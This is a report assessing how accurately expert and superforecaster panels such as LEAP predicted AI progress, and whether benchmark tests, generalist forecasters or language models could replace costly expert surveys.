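The forecast for FrontierMath at first looked slightly too high. When LEAP's members answered in summer 2025, the record was 19%. Google's Gemini 2.5 raised it to 29% in August, and the record was unchanged when Murphy and colleagues published their results in November. In December, OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2. Three-quarters of the experts had given a central estimate of 37.5% or less for the end of the year. But the median expert had allowed a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so 40.3% was within the range a typical member considered plausible. The official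 result depends on tests by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark.

The median expert also predicted 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Neither forecast can be given a final score before its date. Members of the public expected 38% and 50%. GPT-5.2 passed the public's 2027 figure two years early, so the experts were clearly closer, though they too had expected slower progress in 2025.

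The programming forecast was even further off. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress and that the final score for this question would be at least 33%.

The forecasts of task length were still too low, even though they were made in spring 2026, when the members had seen much more of what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours for the end of the year and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. Anthropic's Mythos preview passed the public's figure in May, and a further 10% increase would take AI past the experts' figure. At the pace METR estimated in November 2026, a 10% increase takes about two weeks. AI had therefore almost certainly passed the experts' forecast long before the end of the year.

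METR's estimate is for tasks that AI completes half the time, while LEAP asked about 80% success, and task lengths at the two success rates may not grow at the same speed. Any difference matters more for another LEAP question, which asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, AI would reach eight hours in about five months at METR's pace, or ten months at half that pace, so all three dates look late.

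### The Riemann hypothesis and LEAP's 60%

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP's members considered the question in August and September 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a computer language that checks every logical step, according to Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code and that two Lean organisations endorsed it the day after the announcement.

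LEAP's official answer may take longer. Its rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and testimony that AI helped substantially. Most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which should help to meet this condition.

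AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the Institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof. LEAP's organisers could count the proof sooner, because their rules don't require the Institute to have paid the prize. A delay could affect the answers only if it lasted past the end of 2027, the earliest date in the question.

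The median expert gave a 60% chance of a solution by the end of 2040. This is a probability, not a predicted date, so it would be wrong to say the experts were 14 years out. If LEAP counts the proof, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The 20% forecast for 2030 gets 0.64, which is much worse.

One event can't show that even the 20% forecast was unreasonable. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, about ten should happen, and if none do, the forecasts were probably too high. To find out whether LEAP's 20% forecasts are too low, the organisers need to check many of them. If, say, 20 out of 50 came true, that would suggest a problem.

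The proof is still evidence about which experts to believe. Suppose each expert thought that, as long as nobody had found a solution, the chance of finding one was the same in every month up to the end of 2030. A 20% chance over the whole period then implies about a 5% chance in the first 14 months. The table shows the same calculation for experts at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Expert | Chance by the end of 2030 | Brier score if the proof counts | Implied chance in the first 14 months |
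|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the bottom quarter | 10% | 0.81 | 2% |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 5% |
| Edge of the top quarter | 50% | 0.25 | 14% |

The early proof was about six times as likely on the optimistic expert's view as on the pessimistic expert's. Someone who had trusted the two experts equally should now put odds of about six to one on the optimist's view of AI and mathematics. That is a large change of mind from one event, but it still leaves about a 14% chance that the pessimist had the better view and was unlucky.

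Early results also make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. A question about whether AI will do something by 2030 can resolve "yes" as early as 2026, but "no" only at the end of 2030. Suppose LEAP had asked ten such questions, the median expert had answered 20% to each, and two of the events had happened by now. The forecasts might be perfectly accurate, but scoring only the finished questions would show that every event given a 20% chance had happened. A fair assessment would require waiting for each deadline or comparing the number of early "yes" results with the number the forecasts implied.

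This bias affects LEAP's questions about the Millennium Prize Problems and eight-hour tasks. It also affects forecasts of the best score on a benchmark, because the score can pass a forecast early but can't be known to fall short until the deadline. It doesn't affect the FrontierMath forecast for 2025 or the tournament's question about Olympiad gold by 2025, because both deadlines have passed. Progress on both was faster than the median forecast, so the bias can't explain all of the apparent pessimism.

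### Whether a record of errors is useful

A sceptic could conclude that these surveys mostly record what experts thought about the last generation of AI. The best evidence for this view is that publishing the errors of the 2022 tournament didn't prevent new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and two months later LEAP's experts began making the programming forecasts that soon went out of date. Some of them may never have seen the review, and a few may have raised their forecasts because of it, but organisers can't assume that publishing a mistake will stop experts from repeating it.

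Some of LEAP's questions can't test whether the experts are right about AI. In spring 2026, the organisers asked for the chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. They defined this as a commercial system that could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work without costing too much. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The panel's future opinion will settle this question, which is a similar weakness to the one titotal found in LEAP's scenarios. If members are slow to recognise such a system, a late forecast will score well even though the system arrived years earlier. The organisers don't plan to score the question about AI's impact on Nate Silver's scale, because they consider it inherently subjective.

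The case for keeping a record is stronger given what officials would otherwise hear, such as the predictions by AI company leaders that Murphy and colleagues collected. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. A month earlier, Elon Musk had written that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. On mathematics, the leaders' general expectation of rapid progress now looks more accurate than the caution of LEAP's median expert. But their statements are hard to score because they gave no exact probabilities or rules for deciding what would count, so a leader who turns out to be wrong can say that people misunderstood the claim.

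The errors of LEAP's experts can be measured. Suppose the experts gave each of 50 AI capability milestones a 20% chance of being reached by its deadline, and 20 were reached. An official could then treat the next 20% forecast of this kind as roughly 40%, and the survey would be useful even though its experts were consistently too cautious. This correction works only if the errors are fairly stable, and it could easily overshoot if experts had already begun to raise their forecasts.

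LEAP doesn't yet provide the figures for such a correction, and four questions chosen because events have overtaken them are no substitute. The organisers could publish a yearly table of every question that has reached its deadline, including those on which the experts did well, with the score of the median forecast beside the score from extending the trend. The table should show capabilities separately from the use of AI. It would cost little compared with the panel's fees, and officials could see whether the forecasts they were paying for were more accurate than extending the trend.

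A good record on short-term questions may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters on questions up to 2025 did not differ consistently in their views about catastrophic risks by 2100, so the early results gave no clear reason to prefer high or low estimates of these risks. More of the tournament's questions reach their deadlines in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The 2030 results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which is closer to how far ahead many governments have to plan.

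## Replacing expert time with direct tests, generalist forecasters and language models

Organisers can save expert time by testing AI systems directly, asking generalist forecasters, or having language models answer the questions. Each substitute works well for some survey questions and badly for others.

### The OECD's turn to benchmark results

By the end of 2022, the OECD's experts mostly agreed about AI when they talked but still gave different ratings. Baret and colleagues explain that the project therefore began to gather results from benchmarks, competitions and formal evaluations. Researchers were already producing these in huge numbers, and the experts had been relying on them. The experts' main job changed from guessing whether AI could answer a question to finding relevant test results and interpreting them.

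Once someone has written a test, staff can run it on each new model within days, without asking dozens of specialists for hours of ratings. A test also avoids arguments about which hypothetical system the experts should consider. But it can cover only existing systems, and only abilities that someone has found a way to test.

The OECD used the results to build its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Some of the 25 researchers who reviewed the indicators assessed the whole framework, and others assessed only the scales in their own field, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*.

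Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and level 5 requires AI to match every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The rating describes the state of the art, so individual products may lack some skills at that level.

For example, CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o reached level 3 on the language scale because they handled several kinds of input and had an advanced grasp of meaning. They fell short of level 4 partly because they made things up and had little ability to keep learning.

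Human abilities change slowly, so these scales should last longer than a benchmark that AI masters within a year. But five levels are coarse, so AI could improve a great deal while staying at level 3. An official who saw the same rating two years running might wrongly conclude that little had changed.

The ratings were also seven months old when the OECD released them. Testing a model doesn't take that long, so most of the delay presumably came from reviewing, writing and publishing. Replacing a survey with tests won't make the results timely if the publisher still takes half a year to release them.

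The OECD planned a first update of the indicators for early 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published new ratings. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses the indicators to compare AI's abilities with those that different occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs were the closest match. Unless the OECD re-rated AI for this purpose, the comparison reflects AI's abilities in November 2024 and may already understate what AI can do.

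### Where tests run out

Language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, but the OECD found no formal assessments for some other abilities, including social interaction and creativity. These are hard to test automatically, because whether someone has calmed an angry customer depends on the customer, and two editors may disagree about whether a story is original. Physical work is hard to test for a more practical reason. A researcher can send a language model a thousand written questions in an afternoon, but testing a robot on a thousand household jobs takes a robot, a house and someone to put things back between attempts.

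The OECD used expert judgement to fill these gaps. Experts also estimated how well AI performs at the higher levels of the scales, where good tests are often missing. The indicators therefore still depend partly on a small expert survey, especially for abilities that AI has not yet mastered.

Good tests also need the same scarce specialists to write hard questions, check the answers and replace questions that have leaked into the models' training data. Together, the 30 people who built the OECD's scales and the 25 who reviewed them outnumber the 33 who completed its 2022 recruitment trial. Unlike a repeated survey, though, most of this work needs doing only once. The OECD also wants to commission tests for the levels that lack them, but it planned only a workshop for 2026 and the first development work for 2027.

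Even with a good test, someone has to decide what a high score would mean. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters considered how test results would change their forecasts. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research, because many of them already expected this by 2027. They would have learned more from AI beating human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. A test of such projects would take far longer to build and mark, so it is useful to know in advance that few people would change their forecasts much because of the easier test.

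### Superforecasters in place of specialists

Direct tests can't settle questions about 2030, but forecasting the answers doesn't require AI specialists. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for the American intelligence agencies. They are good at weighing evidence on unfamiliar subjects, and they cost less. At LEAP's rates, 60 superforecasters answering 12 surveys would receive $60,000 a year, compared with $600,000 for 300 experts. Surveying superforecasters instead would also leave the specialists free for research.

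Murphy and colleagues found the two groups "largely aligned" in LEAP's first three waves. The table compares some later answers, with medians in the first six rows and the share of each group who held the view in the last two. Most of the figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's results for wave 8. The forecast about ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, comes from wave 5, as quoted by Good Judgment.

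| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% | 80% |
| If so, the year | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 |
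| Public's median for the same event | 2033 | 2033 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% |

In 2025 the superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, but in these later waves they often expected it sooner. The difference is therefore not stable enough for an organiser to survey only superforecasters and add a fixed correction. The groups also disagreed more about AI's effects on people than about its abilities. With about 60 superforecasters and at least 204 experts, the gap between their answers about relationships is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real.

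An organiser can use superforecasters to estimate what experts would say, at least on well-explained forecasting questions, if the two groups usually give nearly the same median. Their medians were also close in METR's pilot, which asked how likely a threefold acceleration in AI development would be if AI beat human researchers on month-long projects. The median expert gave a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster gave 18%.

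Agreement doesn't show that either group is right. LEAP's members all see the same background information and past figures, which may make their answers more alike. Superforecasters also read what specialists publish, so some of their knowledge comes from the specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did even worse than the experts on the four AI results.

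Superforecasters are a poor substitute for experts when a survey is meant to show how divided AI researchers are, because they are a different group. They are also unlikely to know whether existing techniques could solve an unfamiliar technical problem, which is what the OECD asked its specialists. An organiser who replaced most of the experts on a panel with superforecasters could still ask both groups the same questions once or twice a year to check whether their answers had diverged.

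### Language models as forecasters

A language model can answer a forecasting question in minutes, while hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The saving is so large that the choice depends mainly on whether the model's answers are good enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with ForecastBench. Every two weeks, its staff give AI systems 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. Half of the questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Software generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as inflation figures and sports records. Scores depend partly on each question's difficulty, so forecasters who answered different questions can be compared.

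*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, the gap had largely closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

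Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The Institute had acknowledged this and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. The superforecasters and the newest models have never answered the same questions, so the Institute's comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each year.

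A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems compete at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. Bots therefore appear to be nearly as good as professionals on ordinary forecasting questions, although ForecastBench alone can't prove it.

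Adding more models did not help. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so an organiser should choose a few good systems rather than average every available model.

#### Copied prices

AI systems do well on market questions partly because of the information in the question. ForecastBench's main leaderboard covers systems that could see a recent market price, which already combines the views of many human forecasters. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly. Bastani and colleagues concluded that several models were simply copying the market price.

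Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether forecasters improved on the price they saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50, the Institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

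Many questions in a survey of AI capabilities have no market price to copy, so a model that scores very well on ForecastBench could be much worse at forecasting how well robots will clean hospital rooms in 2032. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so their scores may also overstate how well they would do on questions without prices.

#### Forecasting AI itself

AI progress is also one of the subjects that AI forecasters predict badly. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In his example, from summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The Riemann proof described earlier came a few months later. That miss alone could be bad luck, but it fits the pattern of earlier years. If LEAP had replaced its experts with these systems, its forecasts would probably have been too cautious as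 well.

Policy questions add another difficulty because they are often conditional, such as how many jobs AI will replace if the government taxes it. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still considered top superforecasters better.

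Results on past events are weaker evidence than results from these live contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that slightly beat the superforecasters on two old rounds of ForecastBench, but the outcomes were already known when it ran. Its developers found that about 1.7% of its search results leaked later information, and even one leak can give away the answer to a question.

### Language models as simulated experts

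Researchers have also asked language models to imitate a whole panel of specialists. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three-round Delphi studies with human experts typically take three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The copies gave estimates and reasons, another model summarised these responses, and the copies then revised their estimates.

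Lorenz and Fritz first checked single-round estimates against three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI system's score and had the simulated panel estimate it from the other systems' scores. With the two strongest models, the average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average. When they removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the estimates became useless on two of the three benchmarks, because they had relied heavily on prior information about each system. On one benchmark, the panel's largest error was for a system that outperformed all the others it had been shown, the kind of system a capability survey most needs to rate correctly.

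They then repeated three human studies, including the malware pilot of 2025. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human group's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. However, the groups were tiny, and estimates close to one group's were necessarily far from the other's. The simulated experts matched human experts less closely on sea-level rise. Their median estimate for 2050, under strong warming, was that melting ice sheets would contribute about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

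The simulated specialists were also much less varied than they appeared. In the repeat of the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model gave first estimates 2.4 points apart on average, and only 0.5 points apart after they had seen the summary. Estimates from the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five characters on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel, and their close agreement is weak evidence of how certain the answer is.

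In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to six people who monitor computer networks for attacks, and to models imitating them, and found similar problems. The models' answers were more alike than the experts' and clustered around the middle of the scale. With only six people and fairly old models, the study can't show how large the problem is today. But Lorenz and Fritz found a similar loss of variety with newer models, so it has probably not gone away. If models replaced AI researchers in a survey meant to show how much the researchers disagree, this loss of variety would make the survey understate their disagreement.

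Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using simulated experts to try out a questionnaire, and one of Lorenz and Fritz's results shows why. The ransomware study told experts that 30% of victims paid and that those who paid handed over $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by victims who did pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. If organisers had discovered the problem only after surveying 300 people, they would have had to discard the answers or ask everyone again.

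### Answers copied from earlier surveys

Simulated experts may also repeat published survey results. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) reports that three models reproduced political scientists' earlier ratings of American government agencies. The models were meant to replace experts because mass layoffs had begun at the agencies, and the news might influence experts surveyed afterward. But the earlier ratings, or articles about them, may have been in the models' training data. If so, the match shows good recall and is weaker evidence that the models could rate an agency that no expert had rated.

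In a repeated survey, copying could hide the changes that the organiser wants to measure. LEAP publishes its forecasts, so a model asked to imitate its experts could look up the previous wave and give much the same answers. The series would then look stable even if the experts had changed their minds. Organisers can check for this by collecting the models' answers to a new question before publishing the experts' answers. If the models match the experts closely on old questions but not on new ones, they are probably copying.

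Using one model to check another doesn't reliably solve the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. In the study of model judges mentioned earlier, nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Style may also affect a model's judgments. Lorenz and Fritz used a model to identify types of reasoning in experts' explanations, and it found every type more often in GPT-5.1's explanations than in people's. But GPT-5.1's explanations were also three times as long, so the judge had more text in which to find each type.

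Models are more useful for helping to process real experts' answers. The organisers of a large Delphi have to condense hundreds of comments between rounds, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes sharing this work between people and AI. One person would need 38 hours to read everything LEAP's members write in a single wave. A model could sort the comments by argument in minutes, and a member of staff could then spend three hours checking a random sample and all the unusual answers, because a summary can easily omit the one comment from someone who knows of a new system.

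A model could also interview experts, asking a follow-up question whenever an answer was unclear. This might offer some of the benefits of a meeting without having to find a date that suits everyone. There is still little evidence that busy specialists would answer an AI interviewer as fully as a human one, so an organiser should try it on a few dozen people first.

### A mixed design

An organiser could combine these substitutes and keep the large survey for questions they cannot answer. The table shows one possible division of the work. The hours are assumptions, except for LEAP's 44 minutes.

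| Part | What the experts do | Expert hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tracking of tests | Write 100 new, unpublished test questions at two hours each | 200 |
| Standing group of 12 specialists | Read the results and discuss them for two hours a month in total | 288 |
| Survey of 300 experts | Answer for 44 minutes, twice a year | 440 |
| **Total** | | **928** |

This design would save almost two-thirds of the 2,640 hours that a monthly panel of 300 experts takes. At LEAP's hourly rate, the experts' fees would fall from $600,000 a year to about $211,000.

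The total cost would fall by less, because building and maintaining the automatic tests would take two full-time engineers, who would cost $288,000 a year at the staff rate used earlier. Adding the panel's fixed costs ($216,000), the design and analysis of two surveys ($72,000), recruitment and handling ($50,000) and four months of staff time to support the standing group ($48,000) brings the total to roughly $890,000, excluding any charges for running the AI systems. That is about a third less than the $1.34 million for a monthly panel.

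A government might want to know whether AI can do the work of a laboratory technician. Software would run the relevant tests on each new model and record the scores. The 12 specialists would judge whether a high score on written questions about experiments meant that AI could run a real one, and would point out that nobody had tested it on handling glassware. The large survey would show when specialists expect AI to be able to do the whole job and how much they disagree.

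Superforecasters and language models could provide updates between the surveys. Sixty superforecasters answering four times a year would cost another $20,000 in fees. In the two main surveys, the superforecasters and models would answer the same questions as the experts, which would show whether they were still a reasonable substitute. The organiser should publish their forecasts separately from the experts' answers, so that nobody mistakes a model's estimate for a change in expert opinion.

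The standing group would help decide which test results matter and which questions reach the other 300 experts, so anything all its members overlooked could stay out of the survey for years. Replacing four of its 12 members each year would reduce this risk. The organiser could also end each survey by asking respondents to name one thing AI can now do that the tests have missed, which would take about a minute.
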